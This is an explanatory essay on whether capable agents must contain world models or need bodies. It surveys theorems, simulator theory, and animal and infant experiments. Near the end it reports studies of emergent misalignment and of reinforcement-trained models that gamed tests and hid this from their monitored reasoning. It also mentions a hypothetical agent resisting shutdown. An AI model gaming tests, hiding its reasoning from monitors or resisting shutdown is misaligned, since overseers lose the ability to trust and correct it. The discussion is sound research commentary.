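The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose we want to know the chance that tea spills when a robot carries it at a run. We give the robot the goal of pressing a red or a blue button, then carrying a full mug at a run 25 times, making fresh tea when necessary. Pressing red counts as success if the tea spills on at most *k* runs, and pressing blue counts as success if it spills on more than *k*.

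When *k* is 0, a good robot will press blue unless spills are very rare. When *k* is 25, it has to press red, because there can't be more than 25 spills. So it must switch from blue to red as we raise *k*, and the best possible robot switches close to the typical number of spills. If the true probability is 0.5, that robot switches at 12 or 13, which gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52. We need only the robot's first press for each value of *k* to make this estimate, so we don't have to watch it run.

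A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 may press the worse button if that button's chance of success is at least half the better one's. It could therefore switch buttons anywhere from 11 to 14, which would put the estimate between 0.44 and 0.56. Each run uses two subgoals and the button press uses one, so 25 runs make a goal of depth 51. The general bound at that depth is looser than this range because it has to hold for every probability and failure rate.

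| Depth of goals (n) | Failure rate (δ) | Largest error if P = 0.5 | Largest error if P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.028 |
| 5,001 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

Greater goal depth can make up for a high failure rate. An agent whose success rate is only 1% of the best possible on goals of depth 5,001 has the same bound on its model's error as a perfect agent on goals of depth 51. So an agent with even a low guaranteed success rate on very long tasks must have an accurate model.

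The last column is less reassuring. If an event happens one time in a hundred, an error of 0.02 is twice its probability, and a perfect agent at depth 51 might treat the event as impossible. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited horizons need only learn the more common transitions. This is a serious gap in understanding what matters, because a rare event, such as a bad reaction to the medicine, may matter more than all the common ones.

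The procedure recovers the world's actual probabilities from the agent's behaviour, to within a known error. Other theorems in decision theory show only that an agent whose choices are consistent enough acts *as if* it had certain beliefs, which may be false. Nor can the procedure find a model in just any behaviour. A robot that pressed buttons at random would not meet the theorem's conditions, so we could not learn anything about tea from its presses.

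### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues prove that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired state at the next step, but it doesn't need to know how likely. Their proof uses a world where all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then equally good, whatever the probabilities of those effects, so an agent's choices can't be used to narrow down the probabilities.

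Brooks could therefore still be right about some agents. The thermostatic hotplate only has to switch on when the tea is too cold, and the robot that slows down when the tea nears the rim may be similar. The theorem applies once an agent has to string many such steps together to reach different goals.

*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that the best policy for any single goal contains *n* log *m* bits of information about the environment, as long as the reward is not the same everywhere. Here *n* is now the number of states and *m* is the number of actions available in each. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full model of the same world contains 2,000 transition probabilities. The policy therefore contains information about which actions are best, but far too little to predict what each action will do.

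### Testing the method on simulated agents

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated world of this size. They gave agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience from random actions, then inferred the transition probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of up to 50 repetitions, the average error fell from about 0.16 for agents given 500 steps to 0.034 for agents given 10,000.

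All of these agents failed completely on at least some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered a fairly accurate model, which is encouraging because real agents are also likely to be good at most tasks and very bad at a few.

However, the agents already had models. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used the estimates to plan. The method recovered these estimates from the agents' choices alone, but the experiment doesn't show that an agent trained without an explicit model ends up with an implicit one. Only the theorem supports that claim, and its conditions are strict.

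### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, where the agent can see the current state in full and can get from any state to any other. This last condition excludes any world where some mistakes are permanent, such as a kitchen where a smashed mug stays smashed. Richens and colleagues expect more realistic worlds to place greater demands on agents, but the proof does not cover those worlds.

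Even a perfect transition model can leave out causal relations that matter. Suppose each state records whether the light is on and whether the tea has spilled. The model gives the chance of each combination after each action, which is all an agent needs to pursue goals in that kitchen. But these probabilities don't determine whether the light affects the spill, the spill affects the light, or something else affects both. An agent might therefore achieve every goal as well as possible and still not know what to do after someone tapes the switch. Richens and colleagues combine the theorem with Richens and Everitt's and conclude that adapting to changed worlds requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

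Richens and colleagues also say they have proved only that a policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it. A policy could, for example, be a huge table that lists the right move for every goal and history. The theorem implies that someone could calculate the world's transition probabilities from the table, even though nothing in it makes predictions. Brooks was therefore wrong if he meant that a general agent can do without the *information* in a world model, but he may still have been right that it can do without a separate part that represents the world.

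Neither proof refers to bodies. Richens and colleagues define an agent as a rule that takes a goal and a history and produces an action, which could be a movement of an arm or a line of code. Their result applies to both a robot and a program that plays a board game. It also applies whether the agent's policy came from its own experience, recordings of others or its designers.

The theorems do limit what training can achieve, though. If the available data aren't enough to learn a good model of an environment, they aren't enough to train an agent that reliably achieves long-range goals there. Richens and Everitt make the same point about adapting to shifts. Rewarding an agent for coping with many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model, but it can't learn one if the training data aren't enough to determine what causes what.

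### When part of the world is hidden

Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the mug in the closed box, because the agent can't see it. Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) extends their approach to partly hidden worlds. Its agents no longer have to meet a fixed standard on every goal. They need only do well on average, and they can choose at random between actions.

This makes the theorems more realistic but weakens their conclusion. In Richens and colleagues' bound, the error shrinks to zero as goals get longer, for any failure rate below 1. In Nayebi's version for fully visible worlds, the bound on the average error never falls below the average regret, however long the goals are.

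When part of the world is hidden, Nayebi has the agent use everything it has observed so far to bet on whether a certain sequence of actions would lead to a certain observation. For example, the agent might bet on whether someone who opened the lid would see the mug.

Suppose the carer puts the mug in the box on half of the days and leaves it on the counter on the others. Either way, the agent later sees the same closed box. If she put the mug in, it is still there with probability 0.9, and if she didn't, someone else has put it there with probability 0.1. An agent that remembers what she did can bet correctly 90% of the time. An agent whose memory is the same in both cases has to choose its bet the same way in both, even if it chooses at random, so it will be right half the time. It falls short of the best possible score by 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 44%.

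Nayebi's memory theorem generalises this example. If an agent's memory fails to distinguish two histories that call for confident but opposite bets, its average regret can't fall below a level that depends on how often such pairs come up. If they made up a tenth of the cases, with the same probabilities as in the example, that level would be about 0.044. An agent with lower regret must be able to distinguish the histories in at least some of these pairs.

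Of these theorems, this one comes closest to proving that capable agents need object permanence. It shows that the agent's memory must differ according to where the mug went, but not that the agent must represent the mug as an object with a location. Memory also only has to preserve distinctions that the tasks test. If no bet depended on the medicine, an agent could score perfectly without remembering whether the carer had stirred it in.

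We also can't work out how likely an agent must think each event is from its bets alone. It should bet that the mug is in the box whether the probability is 0.7 or 0.9. Nayebi proves that some pairs of worlds have different probabilities but always the same best bets. To recover the probabilities, we have to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and then vary that chance. If it prefers betting on the mug being in the box to a lottery with a 0.85 chance of winning, but not to one with a 0.95 chance, the probability is about 0.9.

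With ten evenly spaced lotteries and no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05. An average regret of only 0.01 raises that limit to 0.15, so the method needs agents that are very good at these choices.

Even an agent that performs perfectly on the tasks in these theorems need not be able to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether yesterday's tea would have spilled if the carer had taken her time. Nayebi shows that knowing the effects of every action is not, in general, enough to answer them.

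Two further results bear on the dispute about bodies. The first concerns tasks in which the right bet depends on a lasting condition that the latest observation doesn't reveal, such as whether the patient is stable or in crisis. To do well, an agent must keep track of that condition in memory. Nayebi compares the function of such memory states to that of the moods and bodily drives that influence an animal's behaviour across many situations, but he makes no claim about feelings.

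The other result compares two agents that do the same tasks almost perfectly. If both make only the distinctions in memory that the tasks require, their memories must match, apart from how each labels its states. This would hold even if one agent were a robot and the other a program with no body. It suggests that having a body doesn't change what an agent must remember for a given set of tasks, though it may well change which tasks the agent faces.

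### Learning the hidden state from observations

All these theorems assume a capable agent and show what it must contain. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) instead examines whether a training method produces a faithful map of the world.

The method belongs to a family called joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn by latent prediction. A network turns each observation, such as a video frame, into a short list of numbers. It learns to predict the list for a related observation, such as the next frame, instead of that frame's pixels. The network could predict perfectly without learning anything useful by giving every frame the same list. The LeJEPA version prevents this with a penalty that pushes the lists towards a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with an equal spread in every direction.

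Suppose the camera's view depends on a few underlying variables, such as the mug's position and the height of the tea in it. A network that encodes the view as a list of numbers might tangle these variables together and still do well on narrow tasks, but Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero argue that it would fail when the world changed. They prove that, under certain conditions, LeJEPA recovers the variables in a linear form, so that each variable is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list. They also prove that the result degrades gradually if training meets its objectives only approximately, and that a linear form is good enough for optimal planning.

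The main condition is that the underlying variables are independent and Gaussian. That might roughly suit the height of the tea, which varies smoothly around an average, but not facts such as whether the mug is in the kitchen or the bedroom, or whether the medicine is in the tea.

*DSReg* (2026) notes another limit, that the method recovers the variables only "up to a rotation". Suppose we plot position against height, scaled to have the same spread. The points form a round cloud, which looks the same after a 45-degree turn. After such a turn, the first number in the network's list might be position plus height and the second position minus height. No information is lost, but neither number stands for the height of the tea alone. Both versions score equally well on the training objective, so training doesn't favour either one.

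To answer a causal question, such as what would happen if someone topped up the mug without moving it, a system has to identify which combination of its numbers represents height. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the network will do this. The theorem also concerns a network that learns from pairs of observations, without a record of any actions taken between them. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) studies when a JEPA that also receives the actions can identify causal mechanisms.

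## The difference between predicting and acting

Language models also learn from records of people's actions. In the first stage of training they take no actions of their own, because every text they predict is already written. Developers then use the same network to write the kind of text it previously only predicted.

### One rule and many characters

In *Simulators* (2022), an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, the pseudonymous writer janus argues that a network trained only to predict is a simulator and not an agent. The network contains one rule for how texts continue. Applying the rule repeatedly makes a scene unfold, and the scene may contain people with goals. Janus calls these characters simulacra and attributes the goals to them rather than to the rule.

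A language model can be compared to the laws of physics, and the characters in its text to people. The same laws govern a carer who keeps a box level and a thief who runs off with it. A failed exam is evidence about the student, not about the laws of physics. Similarly, a wrong answer from a language model shows what one character in one text got wrong, and a different opening might produce a character who gets it right.

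(The word has another use. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), from a company that generates three-dimensional scenes, reserves "simulator" for a model that outputs the physical state of a world, such as the shapes and positions of its objects.)

Janus claims that a predictor can simulate agents with any goals, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of its own power. Suppose a text opens with a carer taking tea to a patient she is fond of. The model will probably write that she walks slowly. If the text opens with a man who wants the patient to miss a dose, the model will probably write that he tips the box. Both stories require the same knowledge of mugs and boxes. So if janus is right, a predictor could track what persists and what changes although nothing in particular matters to it, because what matters depends on the character.

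Janus thinks we would make false predictions about the model if we treated accurate text prediction as its goal and the characters it plays as a means to that goal. An agent with that goal would try to make texts easier to predict, and would resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Training doesn't reward the model for doing either. The model doesn't write anything during training, so its predictions can't affect which text comes next, and training can't favour a prediction for its effects. This argument only covers what training rewards, and Janus leaves open whether a network might develop some other aim along the way.

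*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) connects this view to two others. Jacob Andreas pointed out in 2022 that the training text records the actions of people, who are agents. Murray Shanahan and colleagues argued in 2023 that a language model plays a weighted mixture of all the characters who fit the text so far. If the text says only that a woman is carrying a box, she might be careful or careless, and each further word shifts the weights. This works well while other people supply the words, but a word the model writes itself also shifts the weights, even though it adds no new information.

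### A prize behind one of two doors

A prize is equally likely to be behind the left door or the right door. A model has learned from records of experts who know where the prize is and open the correct door 90% of the time. The records show which door each expert opened and whether the prize was there, but not what the expert knew.

In 1,000 records, experts open the left door about 500 times and find the prize behind it about 450 of those times. The model therefore correctly learns that an expert who opens the left door will find the prize with probability 0.9.

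Now the model plays. It has no idea where the prize is, so it picks left half the time, as the experts did. If it treats its own pick as it would treat an expert's, it calculates

P(prize left | pick left) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

But nobody who knew anything made this choice, so it is no evidence about the prize. The pick is an intervention, and the right figure is

P(prize left | do(pick left)) = 0.5.

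The model would be just as confident if it had picked correctly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a version with two boxes and an expert who never makes a mistake, so the model becomes certain that whichever box it opens holds the prize. The paper calls this self-delusion. The structure is the same as in the case of the kitchen light and the spilled tea, except that the hidden common cause is the prize's location instead of the carer's hurry.

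The model can still learn from what it finds behind the door, but it shouldn't learn anything from its own choice of door. Ortega and colleagues compare this to corollary discharge, a brain signal that may also explain why people can't tickle themselves.

Language models can make the same mistake. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, someone asks a model about a research paper, and the model guesses that the author is "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so a name in the training text is good evidence of who wrote the paper. Once the model's own guess is part of the text, the model may treat it as equally good evidence and confidently discuss Maxwell's paper. A bigger model trained on more of the same text could still do this, because it would be correctly predicting how such text continues when a person writes it.

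The problem shrinks when the model has the information the experts had. If the doors had windows, the model's choice would depend on the prize in the same way as an expert's, and both calculations would give the same answer.

### Losing and becoming more confident

Ortega and colleagues show that feedback on the model's choices may not quickly correct it. In their example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert plays the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model that imitates the expert starts by giving each machine a 0.2 probability of being the best.

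Suppose it plays machine 3 and loses. The loss should make machine 3 look worse, and if the model ignores the fact that it chose machine 3, it does:

0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75) ≈ 0.08.

If the model also counts its choice as evidence, the probability goes up from 0.2:

(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) ≈ 0.33.

Choosing a machine multiplies its odds against each rival by six, while losing only divides them by three. So the model's confidence in a machine rises each time the model plays it, even when it loses.

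Ortega and colleagues report three runs of twenty rounds for each method. When the model counted its choices as evidence, it settled on a bad machine in two of the three runs. In one of those two runs, it played the same machine 19 times and won 5 times. When it treated its choices as interventions, it settled on the best machine in all three. Six runs are only an illustration, but the arithmetic shows why the first method gets stuck.

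### What feedback during training corrects

Suppose developers let the model play the door game during training and show it what is behind the door it picks. In 500 games where it picks left, it finds the prize about 250 times. Training usually penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The average penalty is about 1.20 if the model keeps predicting the prize with probability 0.9 and about 0.69 if it predicts 0.5, so training pushes the prediction towards 0.5. The model doesn't need a body for this, but the results have to come from games it plays itself, not from recordings of somebody else's games.

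The model also has to learn what to choose. In the method Ortega and colleagues propose, the model makes a choice and the game responds. An expert who knows the answer then reveals what they would have chosen, and training scores the model on the probability it gave to that choice. The expert's answer affects the score but doesn't enter the model's record of the game. Ortega and colleagues prove that a model that learns this perfectly treats its own past choices as interventions.

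Recordings can't replace the expert. If the recorded expert opened the left-hand door and the model picks the right-hand one, the recording doesn't show how the game would have continued. Switching to a recording in which an expert opened the right-hand door doesn't solve this, because that expert probably chose it because the prize was there. More recordings wouldn't help, since they all have this flaw. As with Pearl's levels, passive data isn't enough by itself, and Ortega and colleagues suggest adding assumptions about what the experts knew.

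The model must also be able to distinguish its own actions from those of others. If half of the training games in which someone picks left come from experts and half from the model, with nothing to show which is which, the best single prediction is 0.7. The correct prediction is 0.9 for an expert and 0.5 for the model. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a word that the model wrote and the same word from someone else as two different symbols.

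### Planning around someone else's mistakes

Douglas and colleagues describe a related fault that can arise even when nothing is hidden. In their card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time whatever comes next, and any other sequence loses. The best plan is to play three diamonds.

A model learns a card game from players who choose their cards at random. Those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they usually go on to play a heart. As a result, only a third of the winners started with a diamond, and the rest started with a heart. If developers ask the model to play as a winner would, it therefore starts with a heart two times in three. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would play two more diamonds and win. The model usually avoids the better opening because the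 players it learned from rarely followed that opening with the right cards.

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining the model on its own games fixes this. In the first round, the model starts with a diamond in a third of its games. It wins all of those games and half of the games it starts with a heart, so the two openings are equally common among its wins. After retraining on those wins, it starts with a diamond half the time, and in the next two rounds this rises to two-thirds and then four-fifths. The odds of starting with a diamond double with each round, and the model's chance of winning rises from 2/3 to 3/4, 5/6 and 9/10.

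They also trained small networks called Decision Transformers on simple games with artificial data, and found that retraining the networks on their own outputs reduced both faults. They hope to extend the result to language models. So although Richens and colleagues proved that sufficiently general agents must encode a world model, an agent can accurately model how other players do and still play badly.

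### Predictors that change their own input

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which perception and action both reduce errors in an organism's predictions of what it will sense. When a prediction is wrong, the organism can change it or act to make it come true. Someone who expects hot tea and takes a lukewarm sip can accept that the tea has cooled or reheat it.

According to *Active Inference and Human--Computer Interaction* (2024), an active-inference agent encodes its preferences as probability distributions, just like its beliefs. Wanting hot tea roughly means expecting hot tea and holding on to that expectation. The agent chooses what to do by supposing that it has reached its goal and inferring which actions would most probably have led there. The model chose its opening in the card game the same way, but it chose badly because it inferred which actions would most probably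 have led random players to the goal. The method only works if the agent bases the inference on its own future play.

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) argue that language models already fit this theory, except that they lack a tight loop between acting in the world and perceiving the effects. They list reasons to expect models to gain this loop soon. Models might then become more aware of themselves, and might be driven to reduce their prediction errors by changing the world.

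This could happen without anyone giving the model a goal. Suppose a model uses an unusual phrase to explain how to carry a full mug, and thousands of people copy the phrase into web pages. When the next model is trained on those pages, any computation in it that tends to produce the phrase will predict the text better. Training therefore strengthens that computation, partly because the earlier model's output changed the text on the web.

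However, this kind of loop can make things worse. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text goes back into its training data, the model will only confirm its own delusions, whereas in Douglas and colleagues' proof, retraining removes them. The two results are compatible because the effect depends on what the new data contain. Suppose the model wrongly writes that it opened the left door and found the prize. Training on that sentence strengthens the mistake, while training on a record of what was really behind the door weakens it. For retraining to correct mistakes, the data must include feedback from the world, or at least from something that can contradict the model.

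Connecting prediction to action doesn't by itself give a system a worthwhile goal. A system that only tried to reduce its prediction errors might do well by making the web as predictable as possible. To protect the tea, it would need to prefer that the tea stay unspilled, and active inference doesn't explain where an artificial system would get that preference.

### What reinforcement learning and tools change

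Tools give a software agent feedback while the model is running, because the agent's commands change its next input in ways that the model didn't choose. But using a tool doesn't change the network itself, which can be a problem. In the slot machine example, the imitator saw the result of every play and still stuck with a bad machine.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on the outcomes of its own actions, making actions that score well more likely. A chess network trained to predict a grandmaster's moves should also predict the grandmaster's blunders, but one trained on wins and losses isn't rewarded for copying them. Janus's argument that training can't favour an output for its effects doesn't hold for a model trained this way.

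When developers reward a model for completing tasks with tools, it is trained on the results of its own commands, so feedback can correct the delusion. Douglas and colleagues suggest that training on people's ratings may improve language models partly for the same reason, though raters can correct a guess about Maxwell only if they know who wrote the paper.

*Simulators vs Agents* (WillPetillo, 2025), a sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong, presents simulator theory as an alternative to seeing AI as either a tool or an agent with its own goals. The goals of the characters a model simulates may drive what the system does, even if the underlying model has no goals. Two experiments from the same year suggest that later training can leave a model looking like either a simulator or an agent.

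In *Emergent Misalignment*, researchers fine-tuned a language model on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions and praised Hitler. The effect was weaker when the examples presented the code as teaching material. Simulator theory explains this well. Insecure code written for no good reason suggests a malicious or reckless author, and the training made the model more likely to simulate that kind of character everywhere. The result is harder to explain if the model is an agent with a narrow goal about code.

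*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by contrast, reports that models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes cheated at programming tasks by making the tests pass without fixing the program, and that their written reasoning showed this. When the researchers penalised reasoning about cheating, the models continued to cheat, but their reasoning no longer revealed it. This looks like the result of training on consequences, since the models were still rewarded for cheating as long as their reasoning didn't reveal it.

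A defender of simulator theory could answer that the training text also includes people who cheat and cover it up, so the penalty merely selected a sneakier character. That may be true, but the theory would then fit almost any result. WillPetillo, Herrington and colleagues (2025), in *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning*, compare this kind of defence to the epicycles that astronomers added to keep the Earth at the centre of the heavens. They concede that simulator theory still lacks small, easily tested predictions. One of their larger predictions is that agents that single-mindedly pursue a goal could become a concern again if new training methods produce more of them.

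### A difference of degree

WillPetillo and colleagues treat "agent" and "simulator" as idealised types that real systems mix. A common way of training language models shows how gradual the mixture can be. Developers reward good answers but also charge the model a penalty for moving away from the original predictor. The best policy then multiplies the predictor's probability for each answer by a factor that depends on the reward:

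new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β).

The number β sets how strongly training penalises the model for moving away from the predictor. Suppose the predictor has the carer walk slowly with probability 0.2 and hurry with probability 0.8, and the developers give a reward of 1 for walking slowly and 0 for hurrying. The probability of walking slowly rises to only 0.22 with β = 10, but to 0.40 with β = 1 and 0.93 with β = 0.25. As β approaches zero, it approaches 1. No point on this scale marks where a predictor turns into an agent. Douglas and colleagues note that one can see this kind of reinforcement learning and active inference as equivalent versions of a single theory, in which choosing an action is a form of inference.

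How much a model's output affects its later input also varies. A model writing a story reads its own earlier sentences, but the only unpredictable part of that input comes from its own random choices. A chatbot gets replies from a person, and a software agent may get hundreds of results from programs in one task. If a model's text influences the web, the effect reaches only its successors, perhaps a year later.

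The delusion also comes in degrees. A network trained on a mixture of its own games and experts' games could assign any probability between 0.5 and 0.9 to the prize being behind the door it picked. But if it picked the door at random, the correct probability is 0.5, regardless of where we draw the line between simulators and agents.

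## Experiments that compare acting with watching

The model in the door game lost its overconfidence only when it learned from games it had played itself. A 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein seemed to show something similar in kittens.

Ten pairs of kittens grew up in the dark, except for about three hours a day on a lit carousel. One kitten in each pair walked around, while the other rode in a small carriage mechanically linked to follow the walking kitten's movements. Both kittens saw much the same scene moving past, but only the walking kitten controlled the motion.

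Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and a steep drop on the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the drop, while the riders showed no sign of telling the two sides apart. Held and Hein concluded that an animal has to move itself to learn to guide its movements by sight.

People who think that AI needs a body often cite this result. In *A Call for Embodied AI*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) take it to show that embodiment is important for cognitive development. But both kittens had bodies, and the rider lacked control over where it went. Paolo and colleagues could accept this, because they count anything that perceives its surroundings, acts on them and learns from the results as embodied, including an intelligent router in a telecommunications network. By that definition, a software agent on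 a server is embodied too, and the experiment is no evidence that such an agent lacks anything.

### What later experiments made of the kittens

In 1970, Hein and colleagues let each kitten use one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. The kitten later passed the cliff test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other. This ruled out timidity or slow responses caused by riding as the reason the earlier riders had failed, since these would have affected the results with both eyes.

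Riding also seems to have done some harm. Kittens that rode first and walked later needed more hours of walking to learn a simple visual response than kittens that had walked from the start. A rider's own movements were mostly unrelated to how the scene moved past it, and the kittens that rode first may have had to unlearn this pattern.

Other researchers found the original result hard to repeat. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that the riders had simply paid less attention. They let some kittens watch toy cars racing round a track, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups could later judge depth on the cliff, although they had not walked, but kittens that had the same amount of light and nothing to hold their attention could not. The toy-car result is the bigger problem for Held and Hein's conclusion, because the kittens that watched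 the cars had no control over where the cars went.

Held's experiments on people had a similar history. People who look through a prism that shifts everything to one side miss when they reach for things, but they usually adapt with practice. Held and his colleagues found that people adapted when they moved their own hand, but not when an experimenter moved it for them. People who walked about wearing prisms also adapted, but people who were pushed in a wheelchair did not. In 1964, Held and a colleague let people drive the wheelchair themselves, and they still didn't adapt. Apparently, they had to make the particular movement that the prism had disrupted, and choosing where to go was not enough.

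Several other teams found no significant difference between active and passive movement, and a few found that people could adapt without moving at all. By the late 1970s, most researchers in the field had concluded that active movement helps people adapt but isn't essential. The psychologist Irving Rock argued that movement mattered only because it let people pick up certain information. If he was right, a system that could get the same information another way would not need to move.

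### Expecting hidden objects to persist

Keeping track of a mug in a box is very different from judging a drop, but the psychologist Jean Piaget thought that it also required action. He believed that infants develop object permanence by looking at, grasping and searching for things. According to *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (Wood, Ullman and colleagues, 2024), he thought it emerged at eight or nine months, because younger infants do not search for an object they have seen someone hide. Other researchers have replicated that finding many times.

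However, an infant might know where a toy is but be unable to plan the movements needed to get it. In 1985, Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman avoided this problem with a violation-of-expectation test, which measured only how long infants looked. Five-month-olds watched a screen swing back and forth through a half-circle, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then placed a box in the screen's path, where the rising screen would hide it. In one event the screen stopped at the box, and in the other it swung all the way over, as though the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the full swing, even though they had already seen that movement many times. Baillargeon later found the same pattern in some infants of three and a half months.

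Critics replied that infants may just prefer to watch a screen that moves further and for longer. Even if the infants were surprised, this would show that they expected something to block the screen, not that they could find the box. But there is other evidence against Piaget's timing besides the drawbridge experiments. Wood and colleagues cite simpler reaching tasks and studies of how infants track objects, which suggest that infants have some expectation of permanence in the first few months.

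So searching for objects is probably not how infants learn that objects persist. They may still learn it partly by acting, since a three-month-old has spent many hours moving its eyes and head. To find out whether infants need any experience at all to know that objects persist, researchers would have to control everything they saw from birth, which nobody can do with a child.

### Raising chicks in a world that breaks the rules

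Chicks can walk and look for things soon after hatching, and they become attached to the first moving object they see. Wood and colleagues hatched eight chicks in darkness and raised each alone in a chamber whose walls displayed a virtual room containing one moving object. For the first four days nothing passed in front of the object, so the chicks had no chance to learn what happens to hidden things.

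In the tests that followed, two virtual screens rose from the floor when the chick approached the object. Sometimes the object moved behind one of the screens. At other times a screen slid across to cover the object and then slid back, taking the object with it. The second case is much like the mug that moves with its box, since the chick has to work out the object's new position from the screen's movement.

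Wood and colleagues ran more than 700 trials with each chick, so they could analyse every bird separately. In the first minute after the object disappeared, all eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen when the object had moved by itself, and seven of the eight did so when the screen had carried it. The preference was weak by the second minute. The test in which the screen carried the object was harder, but a chick could also have passed it by going to whichever screen had just moved.

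In the second experiment, four chicks grew up in a world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other, and four grew up in a normal world. The unnatural world was just as predictable, and the chicks raised in it saw thousands of these events. When the experimenters then left the object hidden, all eight chicks spent more of the first minute near the screen it had gone behind than near the other.

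This is hard to explain if chicks learn object permanence from the statistics of what they see. Wood and colleagues conclude that the ability develops before hatching. They suggest that waves of spontaneous activity in the unborn animal's retina might train its brain. These waves are compact patches that move along continuous paths, much as objects do. Experience still plays a part, because earlier work found that chicks raised with objects that *visibly* jump from place to place develop impaired object permanence.

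Eight chicks is a small sample, and a chick could have passed the second experiment by returning to where it last saw the object. Still, the combined evidence counts against any claim that an animal has to learn object permanence by handling or searching for things. We can infer less about machines from it, because an animal can inherit an expectation that evolved over millions of years as its ancestors acted in the world, whereas an artificial system has to get it from its designers or its data.

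*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared neural networks with data from 35 chicks that had each seen a single object, which turned back and forth through 60 degrees. The chicks could later recognise it from eleven new ranges of viewpoints. Pandey and colleagues built a virtual copy of the chamber in a video game engine and moved a simulated agent around it to collect 10,000 first-person images for each version of the chamber. They trained networks on these images without labels. The networks learned to recognise the object from new views, and those that used the order of the images in time made errors similar to the chicks'.

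Much like the riding kittens, the networks had no control over their view, which someone else's movement produced, and for this task that was enough. But the views came from something moving around the object, so the study doesn't show that unrelated snapshots would work as well. Pandey and colleagues also measured recognition with a simple classifier that they trained on some of the test images, which gave the networks some help that the chicks didn't have. And they tested whether the networks could recognise an object in view, not whether they could keep track of a hidden one. Other researchers have given permanence tests to models trained on video.

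### Mittens that pick things up

Three-month-old infants swat at toys but can rarely pick them up. In 2002, Amy Needham and colleagues gave some of them mittens with Velcro palms, which stuck to toys that had matching strips. After about two weeks of short daily sessions, these infants explored objects more than infants without the training did.

Jessica Sommerville, Amanda Woodward and Needham then asked whether a few minutes with the mittens would change how infants saw other people's actions. They showed infants a hand reaching repeatedly for one of two toys and then swapped the toys' positions. Infants who had already used the mittens looked longer when the hand reached for the other toy than when it took a new path to the same toy. They seemed to have noticed which toy the person wanted. Infants who had not yet used the mittens showed no such difference.

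In 2014, Sarah Gerson and Woodward compared infants who used the mittens with infants who only watched someone else use them. Only those who used the mittens responded to the change of toy. This suggests that acting taught infants something that watching did not, at least over such a short period.

The evidence has since become less clear. In 2015, Joshua Williams, Daniela Corbetta and Yu Guan tested whether sticky mittens helped infants learn to reach, and did not find the expected advantage over ordinary mittens. Linda van den Berg and Gustaf Gredebäck reviewed the field in 2021 and argued that the results were mixed and open to other explanations. For example, infants may pay more attention afterwards because having a toy stick to their hand is exciting. Walk had raised the same doubt about the kittens.

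The mittens most clearly affect whether infants recognise someone else's goal, which is closer to understanding why the carer wants the mug than to knowing where it is. They don't seem to teach object permanence.

### People without a sense or a limb

Adults who have never had a certain sense or ability provide a different kind of evidence, because they have had decades to find other ways to learn. In a 2019 study, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues asked sighted adults and adults blind from birth about the appearance of animals. The two groups disagreed most about colour. This would be surprising if blind people learned appearances by remembering what others say, because colour is the easiest of the tested features to put into words.

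A second study, from 2021, explains the result better. The blind participants were less likely than sighted people to say that a banana is yellow or a stop sign red, but they reasoned about the causes of colour in much the same way. Both groups thought that two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to match in colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. Both also reasoned this way about objects the experimenters had made up. Blind people had apparently learned from conversation why things have the colours they do, even though they did not know some of the colours.

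So a person can build a good causal model of something they have never perceived. The same may be true of actions they have never performed. In 2016, Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza found that a small group of people born with no arms or very short ones recognised and predicted hand movements as accurately and quickly as other people. They should have struggled if, as some theories have it, we understand someone else's action by simulating it with our own motor system.

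These results refute the claim that understanding a property requires the sense that detects it, or that understanding an action requires the limb that usually performs it. They don't show that a mind could understand things without any body, because everyone in these studies could perceive and act in other ways. For example, blind people can handle bananas, and people without arms can pick things up with their feet.

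### A network that watches its twin play

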